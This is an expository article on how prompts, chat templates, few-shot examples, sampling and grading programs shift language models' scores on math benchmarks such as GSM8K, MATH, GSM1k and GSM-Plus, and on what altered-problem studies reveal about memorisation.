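A base model only continues text, so the prompt has to make a solution the most likely continuation. To do this on MATH, Yang and colleagues gave base models a prompt with four solved problems in plain text. In one, Terrell usually lifts two 20-pound weights 12 times and wants to know how many times he must lift two 15-pound weights to reach the same total. The solution calculates a total of 480 pounds, divides by 30 and ends with "The answer is: 16". The test problem and the word "Solution:" follow the fourth solution, and the model continues from there.

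Without worked examples in the prompt, a base model might follow a bare question with another question, a row of answer choices or a forum comment. With them, the natural continuation is a solution in short steps, ending with a line in a form that the marking program can find. Each solution in the examples is followed by a new "Problem:", so a testing program can cut the model's output where that label appears. Base models do keep writing after they answer. When Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026) used a small language model to extract answers from base models' output in *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, they had to instruct it to take the first answer and ignore any further questions and answers.

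Some base models need examples in the prompt far more than others. With four examples, the general Llama-3.1-8B scored 20.3% on MATH in Yang and colleagues' test. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the same model, given no examples, solved only 8 of the 500 problems in MATH-500, or 1.6%. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, also a base model, scored 72.2% under the same conditions, higher than its 55.4% on the full MATH test with four examples. These comparisons are rough because the two test sets differ, but that difference can't explain Llama's twelvefold drop.

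The specialised model's lead over Llama is therefore about 35 points with examples and 71 without. The larger figure includes the ability to recognise that a question calls for a worked answer. Qwen's base models probably have that ability because their training text contained so many question-and-answer pairs. (Wu and colleagues suspect that memorised test problems also raise the Qwen scores.)

### Why an instruction-tuned model may not need them

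An instruction-tuned model has seen many thousands of questions followed by answers in a fixed form, so examples in the prompt may teach it little. Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, using the full GSM8K and MATH test sets and instruction-tuned models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, including the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 series. In every prompt, they asked the model to reason step by step and put its final answer in a marked box.

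On GSM8K, much of the apparent benefit of giving eight examples came from the way two open-source testing toolkits, OpenCompass and Open-Instruct, mark answers. Both take the last number in the output as the answer. If a model solves the problem about Mrs. Lim's cows, puts its final answer of 616 in a box and then adds that this is the price of 176 gallons, the program reads 176 and marks the answer wrong. Examples that end with "So the answer is ..." teach the model to finish with its answer. When Cheng and colleagues changed the program to read the boxed number, the zero-shot scores rose above all the few-shot ones.

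That first comparison was uneven because the researchers had corrected the marking only for the zero-shot runs. They then applied the correction to every run and chose the eight examples in several ways, such as by similarity to the problem, by complexity or at random. For most models, eight examples did about as well as none, or worse. With a different number of examples, few-shot prompting occasionally scored higher than zero-shot on GSM8K, but only by about 0.2 points, or three problems.

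They also blanked out parts of the examples to find out which mattered under the old marking. Scores fell when they replaced the questions with "xxx", and fell further when they replaced the solutions as well. But examples reduced to the closing phrase still helped, and scores returned to the zero-shot level only when the examples were fully blank. The closing phrase contains no mathematics, so at least that part of the benefit came from the examples' form.

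Weaker models are an exception. Even with the marking corrected, examples considerably raised the scores of Llama-3.2-1B and two older models, Llama-2-7B and the first Qwen-7B. Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-1.5B did best without examples. When a test compares a new specialised model with an older general one, a zero-shot prompt can therefore put the older model at a disadvantage unrelated to specialisation.

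Cheng and colleagues also tested examples with solutions from two stronger models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5-Max. These generally led to higher scores than ordinary examples, but they beat the zero-shot prompt in only a few settings, such as when Qwen2.5-72B got six of them on MATH. Strong models seem to make little use of what the examples contain. When the researchers replaced half the words in the examples with "XXX", most scores hardly changed, and the 72B model sometimes did slightly better.

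Llama-3.1-8B got 183 GSM8K problems wrong with no examples and 182 wrong with eight, but only 91 problems were wrong both times. The prompt changed the outcome on 183 problems, 14% of the test, and the changes almost cancelled out. If two models get different prompts, their results on individual problems are likely to be less correlated, which would make a paired comparison somewhat less precise. This matters most when the gap between the models is small.

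The study leaves out base models because their outputs in trial runs were often repetitive or ignored the instructions. It also includes no mathematics-specialised models and no newer reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering. Its conclusion therefore applies to ordinary instruction-tuned models and does not justify testing base models zero-shot.

### One model at 91.6% and 57.9%

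Yang and colleagues mostly gave examples to base models but not to tuned models, which lets each kind work under suitable conditions. On multiple-choice tests such as MMLU-STEM, they also gave the tuned models five examples. Scores from different set-ups are hard to compare.

In *Self-Error-Instruct*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B on GSM8K before fine-tuning it, and it scored 57.9%. Yang and colleagues report 91.6% for a model of the same name. The difference is 444 of the 1,319 problems, far too many to be due to chance.

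Both groups almost certainly tested the same base model. Alibaba calls the base version Qwen2.5-Math-7B and the tuned one Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, and Yu and colleagues keep the "Instruct" suffix for the Llama model in the same table. The tuned Qwen version also scores 95.2% with no examples, far above 57.9%.

| Test | Version | Prompt | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | base | worked examples (8 on GSM8K, 4 on MATH) | 91.6% | 55.4% |
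| Yu and colleagues, main results | base | no examples, chat template | 57.9% | 50.5% |
| Yu and colleagues, results by training round | base | no examples, chat template | 55.5% | 32.3% |
| Yang and colleagues | instruction-tuned | no examples | 95.2% | 83.6% |

The gap means that a base model, prompted as if it were a chat model, fails to give the right answer on a third of the problems that it solves under better conditions. It doesn't show how many points the eight examples are worth, because the chat template (a wrapper of special markers that chat models expect around a question) and the marking program changed too. It also isn't evidence of memorisation, because the test problems were the same and any memorised answers were available to the model both times.

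The results on the two tests support this reading. If the zero-shot runs had exposed weak mathematics, scores should have dropped more on MATH, the harder test. But in both of Yu and colleagues' tables, the GSM8K score is further below Yang and colleagues' figure than the MATH score is. Yu and colleagues' two MATH results for the starting model are also 18 points apart, which suggests that scores obtained this way are unstable.

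After fine-tuning on 1,500 examples written by GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 87.6% on GSM8K, and its score on a set of Chinese high-school problems rose from 3.9% to 46.1%. Most of the gain probably came from learning to answer in the expected form, since 1,500 examples are unlikely to have taught that much high-school mathematics to a model already trained on a trillion tokens of mathematics. The two models in the study that were already instruction-tuned, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mathstral (a mathematics model from the French company Mistral), gained only 1.7 and 1.0 points on average over six tests, compared with 24.9 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

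But form can't be the full explanation, because fine-tuning on the original GSM8K and MATH training problems left the GSM8K score at 57.5%. The style of the solutions evidently matters too, perhaps because GPT-4o spells out more steps.

The set-up also affects which kind of model appears to do better. In Yu and colleagues' main results, the general Llama-3-8B-Instruct beats the specialised base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B on GSM8K by 77.6% to 57.9%. When Yang and colleagues compared tuned models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct beat Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by 95.2% to 76.6%. Mathstral's scores in the two papers differ by only four points (84.9% and 80.7%), while the Qwen base model's differ by 34.

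### What a chat template does to a base model

Wu and colleagues measured the template's effect separately. The template marks where the user's message begins and ends and where the reply should start. Instruction-tuned models are trained with it throughout their later training, while base models mostly haven't been. The researchers ran the MATH-500 problems with and without the official template. Both runs used no worked examples and always took the model's most likely next token.

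| Model (7 billion parameters) | Without template | With template |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, base (the parent) | 67.6% | 40.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math, base | 72.2% | 50.6% |
| Qwen2.5, instruction-tuned | 72.8% | 72.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math, instruction-tuned | 83.6% | 82.2% |

The template lowered the two base models' scores by 27.6 and 21.6 points but barely affected the tuned models. Without the template, Qwen2.5-Math leads its parent by 4.6 points, which could be due to chance on 500 problems if only the total scores are known. With it, the lead is 10.6 points and clearly significant. Using the same template on both base models therefore more than doubles the measured advantage of specialisation.

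When Wu and colleagues instead sampled 16 answers per problem and averaged the scores, the lead was 2.3 points without the template and 10.7 with it.

When a template lowers a model's score, recovering that loss during training can look like progress. Wu and colleagues repeated an experiment in which reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 even when the rewards were random and unrelated to whether answers were right. Training began with the template on, at a score near 50%, and much of the apparent gain only returned the model to about its original score without the template. The same procedure gave the tuned version only marginal gains, as one would expect if that version had little to recover.

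Wu and colleagues also attribute these gains partly to memorisation, since they believe the test problems were in Qwen's training data. Their separate memorisation tests are relevant to this claim, but the template result alone is not, because a model could recover from an unfamiliar template in the same way on problems it had never seen.

### Base models that appear to beat tuned ones

The largest prompt effects in the recent literature come from Munjal and colleagues, who compared eight base models with their instruction-tuned versions, ranging from Qwen3-0.6B (0.6 billion parameters) to Kimi-K2 (a trillion). All are general models, so the study doesn't directly test the effect of specialisation, but it shows how large a gap the test conditions can produce. The scores are Pass@20, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of 20 attempts is correct.

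| Model, on GSM8K | Base, no examples | Tuned, no examples | Base, 8 examples | Tuned, 8 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 86.5% | 84.8% | 83.3% | 85.8% |
| SmolLM-3B | 86.5% | 72.0% | 93.3% | 90.1% |
| Llama3-3B | 56.7% | 61.9% | 73.9% | 81.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 97.7% | 67.9% | 93.0% | 96.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 97.7% | 67.0% | 96.2% | 97.4% |
| Llama3-70B | 90.8% | 58.2% | 95.4% | 91.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 96.6% | 69.9% | 97.1% | 95.8% |
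| Kimi-K2 | 98.9% | 67.6% | 97.9% | 95.8% |

With eight examples in the prompt, the Llama3-70B base model scores 95.4% and its tuned version scores 91.5%. With no examples, the base model's lead grows to 32.7 points. Munjal and colleagues conclude that base models dominate in zero-shot tests and that tuned models rely on examples.

Something in the set-up must have lowered the tuned models' zero-shot scores. Kimi-K2, the largest model in the table, does worse than the smallest. Yang and colleagues report 94.1% for the tuned Llama-3.1-70B on GSM8K with no examples and a single answer, while Munjal and colleagues' tuned Llama3-70B reaches 58.2% with 20 answers. The tuned models had to write both their reasoning and their answer in JSON, a structured data format, whereas the base models wrote freely and the small extraction model found their answers. Eight examples brought most of the tuned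 models' scores back above 90%, which fits Cheng and colleagues' finding that examples mainly teach form.

The base and tuned models also generated their 20 answers differently. For the base models, Munjal and colleagues used chain-of-thought decoding, which starts each answer from a different likely first token and so produces 20 distinct attempts. They sampled the tuned models 20 times at a temperature of 0.05. Temperature controls how random each token choice is, and at 0.05 a model almost always makes the same choice, so its 20 answers are nearly identical.

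Pass@20 scores are much higher when a model's answers vary. A model with a 10% chance of solving a problem on each try has a 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%, chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent tries, but only a 10% chance if it gives 20 copies of one answer. The base models' figures are thus a generous upper limit on what they can reach, while the tuned models' figures are closer to single-try scores. The eight-example results therefore favour the tuned models, if anything, since these come within four points of the base models, or beat them, with effectively far fewer tries. Munjal and colleagues leave a test with identical sampling to future work.

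The base models' scores are easier to compare with one another. Few-shot examples lowered the scores of all three Qwen3 base models and raised those of both Llama base models. Wu and colleagues' results also suggest that Qwen's base models readily answer questions without examples, while Llama's need examples to show them the pattern.

Munjal and colleagues report a similar advantage for base models on MedCalc, a set of about 1,000 clinical calculations, but their results probably contain copying errors. The zero-shot rows for the Llama3-3B and SmolLM-3B base models, which come from different developers, are identical in six of seven categories. The one-example row for the Qwen3-0.6B base model matches the zero-shot row for the Qwen3-8B base model in every category. The table can't support a conclusion in either direction until someone corrects it.

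### How the marking program moves a gap

Each GSM8K answer is a single number, while a MATH answer can be a fraction, an interval or an expression. MATH answers are usually written in LaTeX, a typesetting notation for mathematics, and the same value can be written in several ways. Munjal and colleagues graded the same MATH-500 answers with two programs, a standard grader and Math-Verify.

| Model | Standard grader: base | Tuned | Math-Verify: base | Tuned |
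|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 85.8% | 73.4% | 83.0% | 83.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 88.8% | 78.0% | 85.2% | 84.4% |
| Llama3-70B | 52.6% | 59.8% | 53.2% | 56.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 89.8% | 95.2% | 86.0% | 89.4% |
| Kimi-K2 | 93.8% | 94.2% | 89.0% | 88.6% |

The Qwen3-14B base model leads its tuned version by 10.8 points under the standard grader but by only 0.8 under Math-Verify. For Qwen3-8B, a 12.4-point lead disappears. The tuned version of Kimi-K2 is ahead by 0.4 points under one grader and behind by 0.4 under the other, but a gap of two problems is too small to be meaningful.

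Which program is stricter depends on the model. The tuned Qwen3-14B scored 6.4 points higher under Math-Verify than under the standard grader, while the tuned Kimi-K2 scored 5.6 points lower. When Munjal and colleagues checked answers by hand, they found that Math-Verify had rejected a correct ¼ because the model used a LaTeX command that displays the fraction at a larger size. Both programs had rejected the answer "C" where the reference was "(C)". A model's score thus depends partly on whether the program accepts its notation.

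The choice of grader can have a larger effect on newer tests. On MATH-Perturb, a set of altered MATH problems, the tuned Qwen3-14B scores 39.8% with the standard grader and 68.1% with Math-Verify, so the grader also affects how much the alterations seem to lower a model's score.

Mathematical fine-tuning teaches a model to write answers in the form that mathematics benchmarks expect, which general training may not do. A strict scoring program will then count part of this difference in form as a difference in mathematical skill. Some of the specialised model's lead may be useful to people who need answers in that form, but the form is easy to teach, and using it is weak evidence that a model can solve unfamiliar problems.

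### The baselines a fair comparison needs

Giving every model the same prompt can make a comparison unfair. The chat-template results show this most clearly, since the same template lowered one base model's score by 28 points and the other's by 22. Leaving the template off for every model would be fairer to base models, but other models can depend on it, and people use instruction-tuned models with it. It is better to run each model under every prompt that suits its type, publish all the scores, and compare the models' best scores. Choosing the higher of two scores inflates it by about a point on tests of this size, which is small compared with the errors above.

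To say what a developer gained by specialising a model, the smallest adequate set has four models and six runs:

1. The specialised base model and its parent, each with the bare problem and no chat template.
2. The same two base models, each with the same worked examples in plain text.
3. The instruction-tuned versions of both, each with its own chat template and no examples.

All six runs need the same number of answers per problem, the same sampling method and the same length limit. Weak or old tuned models should also get a run with examples, as Cheng and colleagues' results suggest. Marking every answer with two programs takes almost no extra work, and a person can read the answers on which they disagree. Publishing results for each problem makes a paired comparison possible. If the claim is about a new training method, the baseline should be the starting model's best run. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B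 on MATH-500, that is 72.2% rather than 50.6%.

Most of these numbers exist for the 7B Qwen models, but they come from different publications and two versions of the test. In Wu and colleagues' results on MATH-500, the specialised base model leads its parent by 4.6 points when given the bare problem, and the specialised tuned model leads its general counterpart by 10.0 points when each uses its own template. In the developers' results on the full MATH test, the specialised base model leads by 5.6 points with four examples, and the specialised tuned model leads by 8.1 points with none. These leads are much smaller than the 35 or 71 points by which Qwen2.5-Math leads Llama's base model, but they are consistent across both prompts for the base models and across both versions of the test for the tuned models.

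## Results on newly written and altered word problems

When each model gets a suitable prompt, Qwen2.5-Math scores about 5 to 10 points higher than its general counterpart on MATH. Those problems have been public since 2021, so they may have been in the training data. On most tests made of newly written or altered problems, specialised models lose more percentage points than the general models they were built from, but still score well above them. They compare less favourably with general models that had the same score on the original test.

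### GSM1k and its checks on difficulty

If new problems are harder than the old ones, every model will score lower on them, whether or not it memorised the old ones. Zhang and colleagues therefore put much of their effort into matching the difficulty of GSM8K. Their annotators wrote 2,108 problems, such as finding the share price that would give Lee a $24 profit on 6 shares bought at $40 each. A second person solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers discarded the problem if the two answers differed. This left 1,419 problems, which a quality audit reduced to 1,375. Language models do worse with large numbers, so the researchers then dropped problems until the answers were about as large as those in GSM8K, which left 1,205.

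Besides asking people to pick out the new problem, Zhang and colleagues ran two further checks. Fourteen annotators had 15 minutes to solve as many problems as they could. They averaged 4.07 from GSM8K and 4.36 from GSM1k, so the new problems seem no harder and may be slightly easier. Two old models whose training data predates GSM8K also scored about the same on both sets, but this check is weak because the largest GPT-2 model solved only 0.9% of one set and 0.7% of the other.

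For each question, the researchers began the prompt with a new random set of five worked examples from GSM8K's training problems, and the marking program took the last number in the output as the answer. The largest drop was 8.0 points, from 43.7% to 35.7%, for Yi-6B-Chat, a general model. The strongest models of the time showed little or no drop. GPT-4o went from 93.1% to 92.9%, and GPT-4 rose by a point.

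The appendix gives results for four specialised models and for the general models they were built from. Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL started from Mistral 7B, and the three Xwin-Math models started from Llama 2. All four were trained on worked solutions, without the continued pretraining on mathematics that DeepSeekMath and Qwen2.5-Math had. Math-Shepherd was then trained further with reinforcement learning.

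| Specialised model | Its parent, GSM8K → GSM1k | Specialised, GSM8K → GSM1k | Lead on GSM8K | Lead on GSM1k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd 7B | 39.1% → 36.4% | 82.6% → 75.4% | 43.5 | 39.0 |
| Xwin-Math 7B | 14.1% → 11.6% | 55.2% → 49.2% | 41.1 | 37.6 |
| Xwin-Math 13B | 23.6% → 24.6% | 66.0% → 59.6% | 42.4 | 35.0 |
| Xwin-Math 70B | 55.2% → 54.4% | 80.6% → 77.2% | 25.4 | 22.8 |

All four specialised models dropped 2.6 to 7.5 points further than their parents. Going by the totals alone, only the 13B difference is clearly larger than chance would produce. But all four pairs showed the same pattern when Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with eight examples from outside GSM8K, so the larger drop is probably real. Between 9% and 17% of the specialised models' lead was specific to GSM8K, and the rest carried over to problems the models could not have seen.

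DeepSeekMath-RL was also tested, and its results show how much scores can depend on the testing method. It scored 18.7% on GSM8K with the first prompt and 76.0% with the second, while its developers report 88.2%. The low score is almost certainly due to answer format, since Zhang and colleagues mark an answer wrong if it doesn't match the form of the examples. When people read the answers of eleven other models instead, Claude 3 Opus's GSM8K score rose from 80.2% to 95.5%. The gap between the two tests hardly changed for those eleven models, which is some reason to trust the drop from one test to the other more than the scores themselves.

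With the second prompt, DeepSeekMath-RL fell from 76.0% on the old problems to 69.6% on the new ones, the second-largest drop in the table, after Math-Shepherd's. The general Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell only from 77.4% to 75.1%, so its lead over DeepSeekMath-RL grew from 1.4 points to 5.5. This comparison is weak evidence, because the prompt evidently didn't suit DeepSeekMath-RL and that model's parent isn't in the table.

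GSM1k can't rule out memorisation in newer models. Scale AI, where Zhang and colleagues built the benchmark, kept the problems private at first but committed to publishing them by June 2025 at the latest. After publication, a good score on GSM1k, like one on GSM8K, could reflect training on the test problems.

### Two models that break the pattern

Zhang and colleagues also asked whether the models that dropped most were the ones that had seen GSM8K. A model usually gives a higher probability to text it has trained on, so they measured how probable each model found the GSM8K test set. For a text of c characters, made up of tokens x₁, x₂ and so on, the measure is

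(1/c) Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

p is the probability that the model gives to each token after reading the ones before it. Dividing by the number of characters makes models comparable even if they split text into tokens differently. If memorisation caused the drops, models that assign GSM8K a higher probability should drop further on GSM1k. They tended to, but the relationship was loose, with a rank correlation of 0.36 and a p-value of 0.03.

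Math-Shepherd had one of the largest drops of any model but gave GSM8K's text a fairly low probability. Its reinforcement learning used a reward model that scores each step of a solution. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this reward model passed on information about the correct chains of reasoning for GSM8K, even if the problems never appeared in the training data. Their guess is reasonable, because reinforcement learning rewards a model for its solutions and need not raise the probability it gives to the wording of the questions.

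Llemma, by contrast, assigned high probability to GSM8K's text, yet its accuracy hardly dropped on the new problems. Its developers published the training data and reported finding a very small number of GSM8K problems in it, which did not seem to raise its score. A model trained on a great deal of mathematics may also assign high probability to any tidy word problem, whether or not that problem was in its training data.

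Two versions of Mixtral-8x22B make the measure look even weaker. The base version had the lowest probability of all the models and the instruction-tuned version had the highest, but their drops were nearly the same, at 2.0 and 2.6 points.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that leaked test problems are only part of the explanation. Developers can also overfit to a benchmark by collecting training problems that resemble it, or by choosing the saved version of a model that scores best on it. Both are especially likely with specialised models, which are normally fine-tuned on problems in the style of GSM8K. Even after removing every test problem from the training data, a developer can end up with a model that is better at GSM8K than at grade-school mathematics in general. Testing whether the model can recite benchmark problems would not detect this.

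### Eight ways to alter one problem

Testing a model on newly written problems measures how far its score falls but doesn't identify what goes wrong. *GSM-PLUS* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2024) alters each of the 1,319 GSM8K test problems in eight ways, producing 10,552 new versions. In one of the original problems, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three for breakfast, bakes muffins with four and sells the rest for $2 each, so she makes (16 − 3 − 4) × 2 = 18 dollars a day.

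| Alteration | What changes in Janet's problem | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical substitution | 16, three, four and $2 become 20, five, six and $3 | The same steps; the answer is now 27 |
| Digit expansion | 16 becomes 1600 and four becomes 400 | The same steps with longer numbers |
| Integer-decimal-fraction conversion | Three becomes 1/4 and $2 becomes $2.50 | The same steps with other kinds of number |
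| Adding operation | She also uses two eggs for a hair mask | One more step; the answer is 14 |
| Reversing operation | She makes $18 a day; what does an egg cost? | Work backwards to $2 |
| Problem understanding | The same facts in different words | Nothing new; the answer is 18 |
| Distractor insertion | Two eggs go to her parrot, and a neighbour replaces them | Ignore the detour; the answer is 18 |
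| Critical thinking | The number of eggs laid is missing | Point out that the problem has no answer |

GPT-4 drafted the altered problems, and human annotators corrected 18.85% of them. About 97% of the reworded problems passed without correction, but only 30% of the reversed ones did. To set a human baseline, Li and colleagues gave a sample to three people, who scored 96.8% on the original problems and 98.8% on the altered versions.

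Swapping numbers for others of the same length or rewording the problem barely affected most scores, and Llama 2 13B did slightly better with swapped numbers. A model that had only memorised an original answer of 18 would still write 18 when the new answer is 27, so these results suggest that most of what the models learned from GSM8K was not memorised answers.

Accuracy fell most when problems were missing necessary information. Li and colleagues report that open models, including specialised ones, lost nearly all their accuracy on these problems. In one original problem, Mike scores 4 points in the first 20 minutes of ping pong and 25% more in the second 20. With the "25%" deleted, the specialised model ToRA-13B answered 12, based on an invented rule that he scored twice as many points in the second period. Ordinary mathematics training does not penalise such inventions, because nearly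 every training problem has an answer.

Adding a step to a problem or reversing its question also hurt accuracy. Most models apart from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo lost over 40% of their accuracy when the problem had one extra step.

Several of the specialised models in the study answer by writing a short Python program, which is then run. This protects them against arithmetic errors, but they can still misread the problem. In one problem, Jack has $100 and Sophia gives him a fifth of her $100. The altered version adds that Sophia bought a book for $30. MAmmoTH-13B turned every number into a variable, subtracted 1/5 and 30 from Jack's 100, and returned 69.8 instead of 120. In another problem, Paul loses 1/4 of his 80 marbles. When this was reworded as "0.25 of his total marbles", SEGO-13B subtracted 0.25 marbles instead of 20.

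### Absolute and relative drops

To compare models, Li and colleagues use a performance drop rate, which is the share of its original accuracy that a model loses:

PDR = 1 − (accuracy on GSM-Plus) / (accuracy on GSM8K)

MetaMath-7B, a specialised version of LLaMA-2-7B fine-tuned on 395,000 examples, fell from 66.7% on GSM8K to 44.4% on GSM-Plus. This is a loss of 22.4 points and a performance drop rate (PDR) of 33.5% (1 − 44.35/66.72). LLaMA-2-7B fell from 13.4% to 8.1%, a loss of 5.3 points and a PDR of 39.5%. MetaMath-7B therefore looks about four times as fragile as LLaMA-2-7B when the loss is measured in points, but slightly more robust when it is measured as a share of the original score.

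Other reasonable measures disagree as well. The last two rows below come from Li and colleagues' published totals.

| Measure | LLaMA-2-7B (parent) | MetaMath-7B | Which looks more robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points lost | 5.3 | 22.4 | Parent |
| Share of accuracy lost | 39.5% | 33.5% | Specialised, slightly |
| Odds of a right answer, altered ÷ original | 0.57 | 0.40 | Parent |
| Altered versions solved, given that the original was solved | 30% | 57% | Specialised |

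The odds are the number of right answers for each wrong one. MetaMath's odds fell from 2.0 to 0.8, and LLaMA-2-7B's fell from 0.155 to 0.088. Statisticians like this scale because it treats a rise from 5% to 10% as the same size as a rise from 90% to 95%, and the two require a model to learn roughly the same amount. The last row uses the share of pairs in which a model solves both the original and an altered version, divided by its GSM8K score.

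Each measure is flawed when one model starts at 13% accuracy and the other at 67%, so the choice of measure largely determines the outcome of the comparison. The loss in points makes LLaMA-2-7B look better because it can't lose more than 13.4 points. The share lost and the paired figure make it look worse because it probably solved some of its 177 problems by luck, which wouldn't carry over to altered versions.

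For someone who wants to use the model, its accuracy on the altered problems matters more than how far that accuracy fell from GSM8K. MetaMath-7B solves 44% of the altered problems and its parent solves 8%, a lead of 36 points, compared with 53 points on GSM8K. Much of what the model gained from fine-tuning therefore carries over to the altered problems.

By Li and colleagues' measure, fine-tuning did little for the robustness of larger models. LLaMA-2-70B lost 29.4% of its accuracy, and the three specialised models built on it lost 27.7%, 28.5% and 29.6%. At 7B, the four specialised models built on LLaMA-2 lost between 33.5% and 39.2%, all at least slightly less than their parent. MetaMath did best of those four, perhaps because its training set consists of rewritten problems from GSM8K and MATH, some of them reversed, which made part of GSM-Plus familiar in form. The parent model also mattered,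 as fine-tuning Mistral 7B on the same set gave a model that lost 27.7%, as little as the 70B version of MetaMath.

A specialised model is hard to compare with its parent because their starting scores are so far apart. Comparing it with a general model that has a similar GSM8K score avoids this problem.

| Model | Kind | GSM8K | GSM-Plus | GSM-Plus without the unanswerable problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
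| Abel-7B | specialised | 59.5% | 37.1% | 42.3% |
| LLaMA-2-70B | general | 56.7% | 40.0% | 45.7% |
| SEGO-13B | specialised | 72.5% | 49.3% | 56.3% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | general | 73.6% | 61.2% | 63.2% |

Abel-7B is slightly ahead of the much larger general model on GSM8K and slightly behind it on GSM-Plus, though both gaps could be due to chance. The difference is clearer between SEGO-13B and GPT-3.5-Turbo, which are a point apart on GSM8K, while GPT-3.5-Turbo leads by 12 points on GSM-Plus. About half of that lead comes from problems with missing information, which GPT-3.5-Turbo is more likely to point out, but 7 points remain without those problems. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how much mathematics went into GPT-3.5-Turbo's training, so calling it general is an assumption. Even so, both pairs agree with the comparison of DeepSeekMath-RL and Llama-3-8B-Instruct on GSM1k. A specialised model seems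 to do somewhat worse on new or altered problems than a general model with the same GSM8K score.

### GSM-Symbolic and its re-analysis

The best-known study of altered problems, *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates with blanks for names and numbers, then filled in each template 50 times to make 5,000 variants. Almost all of the 25 models tested scored lower on the variants than on the originals. The paper argues that the models copy patterns from training rather than reason logically.

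Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the experiment with 20 of the models, all with downloadable weights. To allow for the fact that the 5,000 variants come from only 100 problems, they fitted, for each model,

log-odds(correct) = a + b · variant + u(template)

where "variant" is 1 for an altered problem and 0 for an original. The term u lets every template have its own difficulty, so that b measures only the effect of altering it. To see how uncertain b was, they redrew the 100 templates at random 2,000 times and fitted the formula again each time.

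The effect was statistically significant for 8 of the 20 models. With 20 tests, one false positive is expected on average. After correction for this, the effect remained significant only for phi-2, a small general model from Microsoft, which fell from 60.0% to 39.7%.

They also found that the templates had filled the blanks with larger numbers than the originals contained, although the original study said that the range had not grown much. To measure the numerical load of each problem, they added up the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers written as digits in it. Janet's original problem has 16 and 2, which gives 1.20 + 0.30 = 1.5, and replacing them with 20 and 3 raises the total to 1.8. After they adjusted for this load, the effect was no longer significant for four of the eight models. Some of what looked like a failure of reasoning was trouble with longer arithmetic. This was clearest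 for phi-2, which scored 63.0% on the originals and 66.6% on the variants when Długosz and colleagues had it write a program instead of doing the sums itself.

The repeat doesn't rule out a drop. In it, 19 of the 20 models did worse on the variants, with an average drop of 5.3 points over all 20, and a test with 100 originals has little power to confirm a drop of that size for any one model. However, the 19 declines aren't independent evidence, because all the models answered the same problems. Slightly harder variants could lower every model's score without memorisation, and the larger numbers in the variants give this explanation some support.

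One specialised model was among the 20, Mathstral 7B, and several versions of the general Mistral 7B were there to compare it with.

| Model | 100 originals | Variants | Change in points | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1, base | 38.0% | 33.0% | −5.0 | 0.19 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3, base | 33.0% | 35.5% | +2.5 | 0.51 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3, instruction-tuned | 52.0% | 45.3% | −6.7 | 0.07 |
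| Mathstral 7B | 82.0% | 75.1% | −6.9 | 0.04 |

Mathstral is one of the eight models with a significant effect and the instruction-tuned Mistral is not, but their scores dropped by almost the same amount. Mathstral led by 30.0 points on the original problems and 29.8 on the variants, so changing names and numbers barely affected the specialised model's advantage.

Długosz and colleagues do suspect that Mathstral leans on learned patterns. Its drop appeared only with the original prompt, a standard set of eight worked examples that has circulated with GSM8K for years. They tried four other versions of those examples:

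| Form of the eight examples | Mathstral, originals | Mathstral, variants |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 82.0% | 75.1% |
| Reworded | 73.0% | 68.7% |
| Reworded, with known facts and goal listed first | 78.0% | 77.7% |
| As short programs | 75.0% | 78.9% |
| As programs, with known facts and goal listed first | 78.0% | 79.6% |

The familiar examples gave the best score on the original problems but not on the variants, as would be expected if Mathstral had seen the problems and the examples together in training. But each point in the middle column represents one problem, so the evidence consists of only four to nine problems. The researchers acknowledge that sensitivity to format alone could produce the same pattern.

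The repeat also casts doubt on a few of the original figures. The largest drop that Długosz and colleagues quote from the first study is Gemma 7B's, from 50.0% to 25.6%. The instruction-tuned version of Gemma 7B has the same 25.6%, with the same margin of error, which looks like a copying mistake. In their own run, Gemma 7B went from 48.0% to 47.7%. Mathstral's figures, by contrast, were much the same both times.

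### Alterations that change the method

Changing only the numbers in a problem leaves the solution method the same, so a model that has memorised the method can still solve it. *MATH-Perturb* (2025) tests for this memorisation with two altered versions of competition problems from MATH. According to *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025), all of these problems come from level 5, the hardest in that set. The simple version has a small change that leaves the method intact. The hard version is also worded much like the original, but its change makes the original method fail, so the model needs a different and usually more difficult one.

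The pair of remainder problems from MATH shows how two similar-looking problems can need different methods. To find the remainder when 1 + 2 + … + 10 is divided by 8, a model can use the formula n(n + 1)/2, get 55 and answer 7. Dividing by 9 instead is a simple alteration, because the same formula works. If the problem asks about 1¹⁰ + 2¹⁰ + … + 10¹⁰, still divided by 8, the formula no longer applies. The quick way is to notice that the square of an odd number always leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 8, so its tenth power does too, and that the tenth power of an even number leaves 0. Five of the numbers are odd, so the answer is 5. A model that recognises "sum of the first ten numbers" and uses the formula gets it wrong.

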